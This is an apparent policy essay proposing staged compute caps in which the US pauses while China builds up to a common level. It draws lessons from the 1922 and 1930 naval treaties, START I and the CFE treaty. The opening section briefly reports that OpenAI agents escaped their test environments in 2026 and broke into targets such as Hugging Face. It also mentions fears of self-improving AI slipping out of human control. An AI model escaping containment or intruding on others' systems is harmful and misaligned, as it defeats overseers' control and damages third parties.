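# Phased convergence schedules for AI compute: the leading power pauses while the trailing power builds up

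## What a phased convergence schedule is and why it is proposed for AI compute

A phased convergence schedule is a timetable in an arms-control agreement. The stronger party freezes or reduces its stock of an item the agreement limits while the weaker party builds, until both reach the same level. Neither may exceed that level afterwards. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 timed shipbuilding among unequal fleets in a related way. For AI, such a schedule is still only a proposal, though the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, has published a plan called Plan A that partly overlaps with the idea.

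The schedule limits AI compute, the processing capacity of the specialised chips that train and run AI systems. A country's compute stock is the total capacity of the AI chips it holds at a given time. The leading power, the party with the larger stock at the start, is the United States, and the trailing power is China. The baseline is the agreed count of each side's stock on the day the schedule starts, and the common level is the final ceiling that applies to both. In between, each party has an interim ceiling, the most it may hold at a given stage. Headroom is the gap between what a party holds and what its ceiling allows. A milestone trigger is a date or a verified condition that opens the next stage. A building holiday is a fixed period in which a party starts no new construction. Overshoot means holding more than a ceiling allows, perhaps by accident. Breakout means deliberately leaving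 or breaking the agreement to gain a decisive lead quickly.

The case for any limit starts with safety. During the summer of 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into several targets, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) recounts that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk then called for a slower pace. They worry that AI systems that help build their own successors could speed up progress until people lose control of it. The usual argument for slowing down by agreement is that a country that slows down alone may fall behind a rival that does not.

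### Why compute is a candidate for limits

An algorithm fits on a memory stick, but a large data centre needs land, cooling and a great deal of electricity. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates the power capacity behind OpenAI's computing at 1.9 gigawatts, enough for roughly 1.5 million average American homes. The chips are also hard to make. One Dutch firm, ASML, builds nearly all of the advanced lithography machines that etch their circuits, according to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). Worse equipment means more defective chips. Blablová and Rahman report that fewer than half of the chips from SMIC, China's main manufacturer, worked, compared with about 90 percent at Taiwan's TSMC on the same generation of process.

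Ownership is also concentrated. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. The US government would therefore have to deal with only a few firms if it wanted to hold its national stock flat.

Although compute is much easier to limit than software, it is harder to count than battleships. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Analysts use this unit to add up different chips, and one equals the capacity of an H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia released in 2022. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that China could hide large clusters at aluminium smelters or near hydroelectric dams, where heavy power use attracts no notice.

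A compute limit can apply to a single training run, capping the computation a developer may use to produce one model, or to a country's total stock, capping the capacity it may hold for any purpose. A cap on total stock covers much more. Epoch AI estimates that a lab with 1 million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at the same time. Each of those runs could comply with a per-run cap. OpenAI also used only about half of its 2025 compute for research and training, and the rest for inference, which is the running of finished models for users. Most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI at all.

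Inference matters to the rivalry because it determines how much AI a country can put to work. Parrack argues that even if American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers, in the economy or the armed forces. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) similarly projected that Chinese models would catch up within the year but that the United States would keep its advantage in total capacity.

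CSIS takes nearly the opposite view. It thinks the deciding factor is whether China can gather enough chips in one place for a single lab to match the best American model, which a country can do even if it is far behind in total. This is a fair objection to relying on a stock cap alone, since a country at its ceiling could still use most of its chips for one training run. A convergence schedule limits how much AI a country can develop and use overall, but it only loosely limits the country's best model. A government worried mainly about that model would also want a cap on each training run.

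### How large the gap is

The newest estimates put the American stock of AI compute at seven to nine times the Chinese one. Parrack used a ratio of about 9 to 1 at the end of October 2026, and two weeks later Dan Wang mentioned a ratio of roughly 7 to 1 in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. In April, Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) had estimated the ratio at between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1 in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. They define a country's total compute as its stock of AI processors weighted by the effectiveness of each.

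The Chinese figures are the least certain part of these ratios. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to add up every chip that Chinese firms could have obtained by any route, and estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. About 460,000 of these came from legal purchases abroad, 452,000 from smuggling and 904,000 from Chinese manufacturers. The largest share, roughly a million, is capacity that Chinese firms use remotely in data centres outside China. A separate estimate for the same newsletter, based on how much compute China's AI models would need, came to nearly the same total, which is encouraging, though ChinaTalk claims little precision.

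The ratio of US to Chinese compute depends heavily on whether China's total includes the million chips it uses remotely. ChinaTalk includes them, which gives China 2.8 million of a world total of 20 million. If all the rest are credited to the United States, which is too generous, the ratio is about 6 to 1. The same calculation gives about 10 to 1 if China's total includes only the roughly 1.8 million chips inside the country. Epoch AI's work on smuggling fits the narrower count. Its median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total near 2 million.

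Counting chips without weighting them by performance gives much smaller ratios. CSIS projected 14.3 million AI chips for the United States at the end of 2025 and 4.6 million for China, or about 3 to 1. A large share of the Chinese chips were H20s, which Nvidia weakened to satisfy export rules. ChinaTalk converts 1.5 million H20s to about 224,000 H100-equivalents. Measuring by location instead, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) note in *The Compute Coalition* that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, regardless of who was using them.

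A reasonable working figure is 9 to 1, though 6 to 1 or 10 to 1 would also be plausible. The lead in compute is in any case much longer than the lead in models. Wang puts American labs six to nine months ahead of Chinese labs, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the Chinese labs up to nine months behind. Parrack describes the compute lead as a matter of years.

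### Three simpler agreements and their faults

Two governments that wanted to limit compute would have options that are easier to write down than a phased schedule. They could stop building immediately, fix the ratio between their stocks, or move straight to equal ceilings.

A freeze at present levels requires nobody to scrap anything, but it leaves China with about a ninth of the American stock for as long as the agreement lasts. CSIS reports projections that by 2030 training a single frontier model may take millions of chips, which would use up most or all of China's frozen stock but only part of America's. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes China's latest five-year plan, which calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights of science ...". The plan is not a negotiating position, but it seems safe to infer that Beijing would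 refuse a freeze on these terms.

Fixed ratios already appear in American policy debate, but as rules for export licences rather than terms to offer China. Phillips-Robins and Tan suggest that Washington sell chips to China only as long as the American advantage stays around 8 or 9 to 1. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants sales to stop whenever the advantage drops below 10 to 1. A ratio written into a treaty would at least let the trailing power grow. But if stocks of 18 million and 2 million H100-equivalents both doubled, the ratio would stay at 9 to 1 while the gap grew from 16 million to 32 million. China would be agreeing to stay behind permanently, by an ever larger margin. A ratio also wouldn't slow the buildup without a ceiling on the total, since each chip China adds would entitle the United States to nine more.

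A ratio also magnifies mistakes in counting. If inspectors miss 100,000 H100-equivalents on the Chinese side, the American ceiling is 900,000 too low. Errors of that size are likely. Phillips-Robins and Tan point out that the Trump administration expected Huawei to produce 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis expected about 800,000.

Immediate equality would not work for the United States, which would give up its whole advantage before learning whether China keeps to the terms. At a compute ratio of 9 to 1, the United States could reach equality by switching off eight of every nine chips it has. Alternatively, China could come up to the American level, but on ChinaTalk's figures that would take some 14 million H100-equivalents, about sixteen times what Chinese manufacturers have supplied so far. No agreement could bring that about in a year or two unless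 the United States shipped the missing chips itself.

A phased schedule is meant to give each side the terms without which it would reject a deal. China gets the right to build up its compute by set dates and, at the end, the same ceiling as the United States. The United States keeps its lead through the early years, when trust is lowest, and gives it up in stages while it watches what China does. If the schedule holds American compute constant rather than cutting it, the United States also avoids scrapping large amounts of hardware.

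Both sides would still have to give up a lot. American technology companies are spending about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, according to Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, and OpenAI's capacity quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. A pause would end that kind of growth. China would have to stop at the common level even if its factories could go further, and before that it would have to open its compute stock to counting. This may be the harder concession, because CSIS thinks the weaker power in such a contest gains by concealing what it has. China can also build up only if it can make or buy the chips, which American export controls exist to prevent. A schedule that left those controls unchanged might give China a right to build that it could not use.

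Parrack's argument shows where the main disagreement lies. He thinks the United States has room to slow its AI research because it has nine times China's compute, and a convergence schedule would remove that advantage. A reader who accepts his reasoning, and who thinks the United States can manage the risks without a treaty, has little reason to want convergence. The case for convergence depends on two further beliefs: that safety requires Chinese as well as American restraint, and that China will not sign any agreement that permanently holds it to a ninth of American compute. The second belief is more likely to be true.

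### Where the talks stand

Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026 produced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a short notice from the Chinese state news agency, lists the same two results as the White House, which calls AI "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Lonergan classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. She does not count them as arms control because they come with no verification or enforcement and do not change the balance of AI power.

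Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third summit of the year. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, says Trump called them "joint guardrails" but offered no details. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). They disagreed on wider rules, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported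 that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open. The two governments have not agreed to any cap on compute.

American policy is meanwhile widening the compute gap between the two countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes a rule that took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter essay *AI*, describes the rule as part of a wider move that month, which also covered chip smuggling and the training of Chinese models on the outputs of American ones. Remote capacity makes up more than a third of the compute that ChinaTalk credits to China. If the rule cuts off most of it, China would start any schedule further behind, with the American lead closer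 to 10 to 1 than to 6 to 1.

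## How the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 timed unequal shipbuilding

Two interwar naval treaties are the closest precedents for an arms timetable among unequal powers. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the first in Washington in February 1922. All five signed the second in London in April 1930, but France and Italy did not accept its main limits. Under the treaties, Britain and the United States converged on a common level for battleships, but Japan had to stay below them in almost every kind of ship. The treaties are therefore more useful for learning how to write a timetable than for judging whether a trailing power can catch up under one.

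The 1922 treaty interrupted an expensive shipbuilding race. Congress had approved the largest naval expansion in American history, and the Japanese parliament had voted for a fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. In November 1921, U.S. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed that the powers stop building such ships, scrap many of those they had and hold their fleets to a fixed ratio, according to the historian Roger Dingman's account for the U.S. Naval Institute. The delegates took ninety days to turn his proposal into a treaty.

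### The ten-year holiday of 1922

The 1922 treaty limited capital ships, which in practice meant battleships and battlecruisers. It defined them as warships, other than aircraft carriers, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than 8 inches. The treaty text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) listed by name the ships each navy could keep at the start. Article IV capped the tonnage that would eventually replace them. A third rule barred the parties from laying down (starting construction of) a new capital ship until ten years after 12 November 1921, the day the conference opened.

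| | Capital ships kept in 1922 | Their tonnage | Ceiling on replacement tonnage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 22 | 580,450 | 525,000 |
| United States | 18 | 500,650 | 525,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 315,000 |
| France | 10 | about 217,700 | 175,000 |
| Italy | 10 | about 179,900 | 175,000 |

(The treaty lists the French and Italian ships in metric tons. The table converts them to the long tons it uses for the others.)

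Britain, France and Italy all started above their ceilings without breaking the 1922 treaty, because Article IV applied only to the replacement fleet. Each navy started with the ships the treaty named and had to meet its ceiling once it had replaced them.

The building holiday restricted the start of construction rather than the size of the fleet, and other governments could observe construction starts fairly easily. Once the holiday ended, a navy could replace a capital ship twenty years after that ship was completed, and could lay the new keel up to three years earlier. Each government had to tell the others promptly when it authorised a replacement, laid the keel and finished the ship. A navy that lost a ship by accident could replace it at once, even during the holiday.

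### How Britain and the United States became equal

The treaty's tables for the United States, Britain and Japan set out, year by year up to 1942, how many ships each could lay down, how many it would complete and which old ones it had to scrap. The official British print, His Majesty's Stationery Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), gives these totals at the years when they change:

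| Year | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1922 | 18 | 22 | 10 |
| 1925 | 18 | 20 | 10 |
| 1934 | 17 | 18 | 10 |
| 1935 | 16 | 16 | 9 |
| 1936 | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| 1942 | 15 | 15 | 9 |

Britain began with a lead of 79,800 tons over the United States, or about 16 percent. Two exceptions to the building holiday removed more than half of it. The United States could finish two battleships of the West Virginia class already under construction, after which it had to scrap the older North Dakota and Delaware. That took the American total from 500,650 to 525,850 tons. Britain could build two new ships of up to 35,000 tons each and then had to scrap four old ones, which took its total from 580,450 to 558,950 tons. These changes reduced the gap to 33,100 tons.

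To close the rest of the gap, both navies were to scrap old battleships faster than they completed new ones from 1934, until each had fifteen in 1936. The American and British tables show the same total for every year from then on. Fifteen ships of the maximum permitted size, 35,000 tons, come to exactly 525,000 tons.

The two fleets converged on a common level, with the smaller one building while the larger one shrank. This was an easy case because the gap was only 16 percent and both navies had plenty of old ships they were willing to give up. By comparison, the American stock of AI compute is about nine times China's.

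Under the scrapping rules, a navy had to begin disabling an old ship by the day it completed the replacement, finish disabling it within six months and scrap it within eighteen. If the replacement ran late, the navy still had to start disabling the old ship within four years of laying the new keel. A government therefore could not keep an old battleship for long by delaying its replacement. A compute schedule that let a country swap old chips for new ones would need a similar deadline.

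Americans later argued about who had given up more for this equality. According to a U.S. Naval Institute (1966) article on American naval law, the United States scrapped 800,000 tons, including fifteen unfinished ships, without any comparable sacrifice by the others. That is overstated, since the treaty's table for Britain also lists twenty completed ships for disposal. Much of what the United States gave up was also a future lead, not one it already had. Andrade, in *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937*, doubts that Congress would ever have paid to finish those ships. If it had, he adds, Japan would probably have built well past its treaty share. A leading power that pauses its AI compute buildup will face the same dispute at home about what it would otherwise have built.

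### The French and Italian exceptions

France and Italy could each lay down 35,000 tons in 1927, 1929 and 1931. The building holiday covered the first two years and most of the third. The French table, reproduced by ibiblio, continues with 35,000 tons in both 1932 and 1933, which brings the new fleet to 175,000 tons. Italy's later instalments were 45,000 and 25,000 tons, which add up to the same total.

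The exception let France and Italy build while the strongest navies stood still, as a convergence schedule requires, but both were already above their final ceilings when the treaty began, France by about 24 percent and Italy by about 3 percent. The French table for 1930 replaces two old battleships totalling some 46,000 tons with 35,000 tons of new construction, so the fleet was supposed to get younger and smaller at the same time. Engvig, in *The Washington Treaty and the Third Republic*, explains the exception as a way to modernise an ageing battle line. France had laid down its first modern battleship only in 1910 and then diverted naval resources to its army during the war.

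France also used the right late. It had been free to start the first ship in 1927, but money was short and the naval dockyards were slow. In 1929, when French planning was well advanced, Germany revealed a new type of heavily armed cruiser, and France changed its design to deal with it. France launched the two resulting ships, Dunkerque and Strasbourg, in 1935 and 1936. Each displaced 26,500 tons.

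According to Engvig, the French delegation cared less about capital ships than about cruisers, small craft and submarines, which French planners wanted for the Mediterranean. The French had come to Washington expecting parity with Japan and felt humiliated to get parity with Italy, but by accepting it they helped keep those other ships free of any limit on numbers.

The French case is therefore a precedent for letting one party build compute while another pauses, but not for letting that party increase its total capacity.

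### Japan's fixed share

Japan was the trailing power that mattered most to the United States, and the treaty gave it no path to equality. Its tonnage ceiling, the tonnage it kept in 1922, and the number of ships it would have had in 1942 (nine against fifteen) were all 60 percent of the American figures. The ships it kept left Japan 13,680 tons below its ceiling, less than half a battleship, and the building holiday stopped it from using that allowance before November 1931.

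In return for accepting this, Japan's navy minister, Tomosaburo Kato, demanded that the powers stop fortifying their bases in the western Pacific. Article XIX froze fortifications and naval facilities on a list of island possessions there, so an American fleet that crossed the ocean to fight would have no strong base nearby. Dingman, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, treats this exchange as the core of the bargain, in which the Americans got the ratio and the Japanese got the limit on bases. Japan's signature is some evidence against the previous section's argument that China would probably refuse a permanent place below the United States, since a trailing power did accept a lower ceiling when it got a military advantage in exchange. But a freeze today would offer China a much worse ratio than Japan accepted, a ninth of the American level rather than three-fifths.

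Part of the Japanese navy never accepted the ratio. Vice Admiral Kanji Kato wanted at least 70 percent and built a faction to fight for it.

### The race in cruisers

The Washington treaty capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons and its guns at 8 inches, but it did not cap the number of cruisers. Within six years Japan had built or was building more modern cruiser tonnage than the United States, and Britain had three times the American amount, according to the 1966 U.S. Naval Institute article. The article attributes this to the other powers putting the money and shipyard space they had saved on battleships into cruisers and destroyers. A 1927 conference at Geneva tried to extend the limits but failed, largely because Britain and the United States could not agree on cruisers.

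### The London treaty of 1930

Under the 1922 replacement tables, Britain, the United States and Japan would have started laying down battleships again in 1931. Article 1 of the London treaty (NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*) extended the building holiday to the end of 1936, though France and Italy kept their unused rights to lay down ships from 1927 and 1929. Article 2 brought the scrapping forward. Within about thirty months, the United States had to dispose of three battleships, Britain five and Japan one, although each could keep one of these, partly disarmed, as a training ship. The two leading navies would reach fifteen ships each around 1933, three years earlier than under the 1922 tables.

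The United States and Britain ended up with equal numbers of ships, but not equal tonnage or guns. If one subtracts the scrapped ships from the 1922 lists and counts the two new British ships at their maximum size, the United States had about 456,200 tons and Britain about 430,500. Britain, which had started 16 percent ahead, was now nearly 6 percent behind. Japan, with about 273,800 tons, still had 60 percent of the American total. StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties* adds that the American fleet had over 35 percent more heavy guns than the British one.

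The London conference dealt mainly with cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Article 16 limited the tonnage that the United States, Britain and Japan could each have in each category on 31 December 1936. It divided cruisers by gun size. Admirals on both sides of the Pacific thought heavy cruisers, those with guns above 6.1 inches, would decide a battle. The United States could have 180,000 tons of them, Britain 146,800 and Japan 108,400. The limits for light cruisers were 143,500, 192,200 and 100,450 tons respectively. For destroyers, the United States and Britain were allowed 150,000 tons each and Japan 105,500. All three had the same limit for submarines, 52,700 tons. Japan's total across these categories was just under 70 percent of the American total.

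A navy above its limit in some category had to dispose of the excess "gradually" by the same date. The treaty set no further schedule for most of the reduction and no yearly maximum, so a government could leave nearly all of its scrapping until 1936 and still comply. The Washington tables were stricter because they listed the ships to be scrapped each year.

Article 19 limited construction in progress by letting a navy lay down only the tonnage it needed to reach its ceiling or to replace ships that would pass their age limit by the end of 1936. It also allowed some early replacement of ships that would become too old in the two or three years after that. Without such a rule, a country could respect the ceiling on completed ships while filling its yards with unfinished ones to complete when the treaty lapsed. Article 20 made an extra allowance for Japan, which could start up to 19,200 tons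 of submarines ahead of time but complete no more than 12,000 tons of them before the end of 1936. Similar limits on compute would cover data centres under construction and chips on order, as well as chips already running.

Article 19 was also ambiguous. Several American admirals read it as permission to replace old light cruisers with heavy ones, because the word "category" might cover all cruisers. In May and June 1930, the three governments had to exchange notes to agree that it did not.

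### Delaying the leader's last three cruisers

Article 18 of the 1930 treaty comes closest to a phased pause by the leading power. Japan wanted 70 percent of the American strength in heavy cruisers, and the United States would not accept more than 60 percent. The American senator David Reed and the Japanese ambassador Tsuneo Matsudaira settled the dispute by delaying the last three American ships. The United States could have fifteen heavy cruisers by 1935. It could not lay down the sixteenth before 1933 or complete it before 1936. For the seventeenth the dates were 1934 and 1937, and for the eighteenth 1935 and 1938. It could also replace any of these three with 15,166 tons of light cruisers.

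Japan's heavy cruiser tonnage stayed at 108,400 throughout. That was 72 percent of the American tonnage if the United States had fifteen ships of 10,000 tons each, 68 percent if it had sixteen, 64 percent if it had seventeen, and 60 percent if it had eighteen. The schedule therefore began with the ratio Japan wanted and ended with the one the United States wanted. But the treaty expired at the end of 1936, and the United States could have completed only sixteen ships by then, so Japan's ratio would not have fallen to 60 percent while the treaty was in force. The parties had also already agreed to meet again in 1935.

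The delay was a clever way to get both governments to sign. But Japan's share was highest in the early years and then fell, whereas under a convergence schedule China's would start at its lowest and rise. Japan therefore had a reason to leave the treaty before its share fell.

The staggered dates postponed the dispute about the final level without resolving it, and the compromise was unpopular in both capitals. In Washington, Senator Johnson proposed that the United States disregard the delay on the last three cruisers, but the Senate approved the treaty by 58 votes to 9. In Tokyo, Kanji Kato, by then chief of the navy staff, insisted on a clear 70 percent in cruisers, and the prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, needed the emperor's help to overrule him. Six weeks after Hamaguchi won final approval for the treaty, an attacker shot him, and he later died of the wound.

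### How far each navy built up to its limits

The treaty set maximums but did not oblige any navy to reach them. Senator David Walsh saw this difficulty in 1930 and proposed a statement that the United States intended to build everything the treaty allowed by 1936, but the Senate rejected it by a wide margin.

Andrade reproduces a Senate committee's comparison of the American and Japanese fleets in February 1932. It counts only ships below the age limit, and it includes those under construction. Set against the London limits, in tons, the figures are:

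| | US limit | US built or building | Japanese limit | Japan built or building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 142,900 | 108,400 | 108,400 |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 70,500 | 100,450 | 98,455 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 88,950 | 105,500 | 110,019 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 62,020 | 52,700 | 79,982 |
| Total | 526,200 | 364,370 | 367,050 | 396,856 |

Japan had used its entire tonnage quota for heavy cruisers, to the ton. According to a March 1938 newspaper report in the archive Papers Past, the treaty's figures for Japanese cruisers came from ships Japan already had, which would explain the exact match. Overall, Japan stood at 108 percent of its limits and had until the end of 1936 to dispose of the excess, most of it in submarines. The United States stood at 69 percent of its limits.

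According to Andrade, at the end of 1932 the American navy secretary counted 21 British heavy cruisers in commission against a treaty maximum of 15, 12 Japanese against 12, and 8 American against 18. In light cruisers he counted 33 British, 20 Japanese and 10 American. The General Board, a group of admirals who advised the secretary, expected Britain and Japan to reach their quotas easily by the end of 1936. The Board was campaigning for more ships, so its alarm should be treated with some caution, but the committee's figures support it on Japan.

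The best figures for the end of 1933 cover the whole American navy, including battleships and aircraft carriers. The United States then had 372 ships totaling 1,038,660 tons, or 88 percent of the 1,186,000 tons the treaties allowed. But according to the 1966 U.S. Naval Institute article, 288 of those ships were past the treaty's age limits, including nearly all the destroyers and submarines. The ships within those age limits totaled 708,550 tons, or 60 percent of the allowed tonnage. A count of compute that gave old chips full weight could be misleading in the same way.

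### Why the Americans left their headroom empty

The United States failed to build mostly for political and financial reasons. President Herbert Hoover saw the London treaty as a step towards disarmament and did not want to start new competition by building up to its limits. Then the Depression cut into federal revenue. In September 1931 he slowed that year's shipbuilding and cancelled the next year's. Will Wood, who chaired the House committee on spending, told reporters after meeting Hoover that month that "no wars are on now and no wars are in sight", six days before the Japanese army attacked in Manchuria.

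Even that did not change policy quickly. In May 1932 the Senate voted 44 to 21 to authorise a fleet at treaty strength, but the House did not act. Policy changed under Franklin Roosevelt, who in 1933 took $238 million from an unemployment relief fund. According to a U.S. Senate document, the money eventually paid for 32 ships. That December his navy secretary, Claude Swanson, complained that the United States was the only treaty power without an orderly programme for reaching its limits, according to *No Service to Peace*, a news report in Papers Past.

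Congress passed the Vinson-Trammell Act in 1934 to close the gap. According to TIME, the navy still needed one aircraft carrier, 65 destroyers and 30 submarines, at a cost of $750 million to $1 billion. The plan was to build them over seven years, which would have completed the fleet around 1941, about five years after the limits expired.

### What unused headroom did to the balance

The negotiators had intended Japan to have about 70 percent of the American tonnage in cruisers, destroyers and submarines, the types of ship that the London treaty was meant to balance. In February 1932 Japan had 109 percent, and it had hardly broken a rule. That figure excludes many old American destroyers, and the United States kept its lead in battleships, so Japan was not the stronger naval power overall. The General Board had warned in October 1930 that "the balance fails unless each navy is actually composed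 of the specified tonnages". By 1932 the Board wanted to rewrite the American plan for a war with Japan.

Andrade argues that the London ratios, which most American naval officers condemned, allowed the United States to expand its fleet considerably while Britain and Japan could not, but that it did not take the opportunity. In cruisers and destroyers, the United States was the trailing power in 1930, whatever its treaty ceiling. The fleets did not converge because it did not build up while the others paused.

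Under both the replacement rules and the article on battleships, a navy does not lose its right to replace a ship by waiting. This is fair to a country that runs into a recession, but permitted construction can pile up and then arrive all at once. Andrade describes how this had already happened in the 1920s, when Congress refused steady yearly programmes and then approved big ones that alarmed other governments. Supporters of a fixed annual programme in 1930 wanted to avoid a repeat. A compute schedule could let unused headroom carry over but limit how much a country may add in any one year.

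Japan, meanwhile, had stopped accepting a lower ceiling. At the next conference, which opened in London in December 1935, its delegates demanded a "common upper limit" for the three largest navies. The British and Americans refused, the Japanese walked out in January 1936, and both treaties' limits on tonnage lapsed at the end of that year. A convergence schedule would offer China the equal limit that Japan was refused.

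China might still doubt such an offer. After watching the American navy fall short for years, the navy's General Board advised in January 1933 that any future treaty should secure the American position at the start of its term, not at the end. "Present preparedness", it wrote, "must not be sacrificed to an illusory future readiness." China could make the same objection if it had a right to equal compute in ten years but no assured supply of chips to reach it.

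## How later arms treaties brought unequal forces to equal limits

Japan demanded an equal naval limit in 1935 but did not get it. Half a century later, the United States agreed to equal limits with the Soviet Union and then Russia in two treaties on long-range nuclear weapons. The two Cold War alliances also accepted equal limits on conventional forces in Europe. The sides started with different numbers and kinds of weapons and had several years to comply, but they reached the limits by cutting the larger force. None of these treaties needed a weaker side to build up, and that buildup is the part of a compute schedule that matters most to China.

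### START I: one timetable for both sides

US President George H. W. Bush and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, in Moscow on 31 July 1991. It limited long-range missiles on land and on submarines, heavy bombers, and the warheads that these carried. Article II, in the State Department's *START Treaty*, set three deadlines, which ran from the day the treaty entered into force:

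| Deadline | Launchers | Warheads | Warheads on missiles only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months (December 1997) | 2,100 | 9,150 | 8,050 |
| 60 months (December 1999) | 1,900 | 7,950 | 6,750 |
| 84 months (December 2001) | 1,600 | 6,000 | 4,900 |

(A launcher here means a deployed missile together with its launcher, or a deployed heavy bomber.)

These limits and dates were the same for both countries, but each had to cut different weapons by different amounts. The Soviet Union had the SS-18, a very large land-based missile that the treaty counted as carrying ten warheads, and the United States had no equivalent. The treaty allowed each side 154 such heavy missiles, which in practice limited only the Soviet Union. In a side letter, Moscow agreed to eliminate 22 SS-18 launchers a year for seven years, according to PNND's *START I Treaty*, a summary from a network of legislators who favour disarmament.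 Those cuts would total 154, half of the Soviet force of 308.

This annual cut is a better model for a compute schedule than the three general deadlines. Under the general limits, the United States might have waited three years to learn whether the other side was complying. With the side letter, it could test compliance every year for the weapon it feared most.

Another drawback of the general limits as a model is that a country below an interim ceiling could build up to it. This mattered little while both countries were coming down from high levels, but an interim ceiling high enough for the American compute stock would not restrain China, which has about a ninth as much. A compute schedule would need a separate ceiling for each country at each stage, as in the naval tables of 1922.

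The starting date also mattered. START I entered into force on 5 December 1994, more than three years after it was signed, and the Soviet Union broke up in the meantime. But the naval building holiday ran from the day the Washington conference opened, so slow ratification could not postpone its end. Missile forces change slowly, which limits the harm from a late start. A leading AI company can multiply its compute within a year, so a schedule that waited three years for ratification could begin with a completely different gap from the one the parties had negotiated over.

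The treaty set equal limits but counted the two sides' bombers differently. Each American bomber with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, for up to 150 bombers, and each Soviet one counted as eight, for up to 180. The treaty also specified when a new weapon began to count. A missile counted once it left the factory, and a submarine's launch tubes counted once the submarine entered the water. A new silo counted when workers had finished digging it and pouring the concrete, or twelve months after digging began if that came sooner. A compute agreement could similarly count chips once they leave the factory.

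START I set equal limits for the two countries, but their forces remained unequal. In July 2009, a few months before the treaty expired, the United States declared 1,188 launchers and 5,916 warheads, just under the warhead limit. Russia declared 809 launchers and 3,897 warheads, about a third below that limit. Russia kept a smaller force than it was allowed, as the United States had done with its navy in the early 1930s.

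### Conventional forces in Europe: staged percentages

NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in November 1990. The treaty text, on the Federation of American Scientists website, limits each alliance to 20,000 battle tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. The Warsaw Pact had many more tanks and artillery pieces than NATO, so its members had to make larger cuts.

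This treaty set interim targets as percentages rather than common ceilings. Each country calculated how much equipment it had to eliminate, then had to eliminate 25 percent of that within 16 months of the treaty's entry into force, 60 percent within 28 months and all of it within 40. FAS's *Article VI*, a commentary on the treaty, explains that the ceilings applied only from the end of the 40 months. Until then, a country had to make the required reductions but could still be far above its ceiling.

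By the end of the second phase, the parties had carried out more than 70 percent of the reductions, ahead of the 60 percent the timetable required, according to the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH. The final phase ended on 16 November 1995.

Percentages suit unequal parties better than START I's common ceilings because they scale with how far each party has to go. A compute schedule could apply them to increases instead of cuts, limiting how much of the gap China may close at each stage. If the United States held 18 million H100-equivalents and China 2 million, a first stage of 25 percent would let China add 4 million, for a total of 6 million.

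But a percentage of the gap means little if the two governments disagree about its size, and the parties to the European treaty disagreed at once about which weapons counted. Before the signing, the Soviet Union had moved large amounts of equipment east of the Urals, where the treaty did not apply. This was legal, but it reduced the amount Moscow had to destroy. The Soviet government then reassigned three army divisions to coastal defence and claimed that their weapons were exempt because they now belonged to the navy. The other signatories rejected this claim, and Western governments delayed ratification. In June 1991 Moscow agreed to count the disputed weapons under the limits and promised to destroy or convert some of the equipment beyond the Urals.

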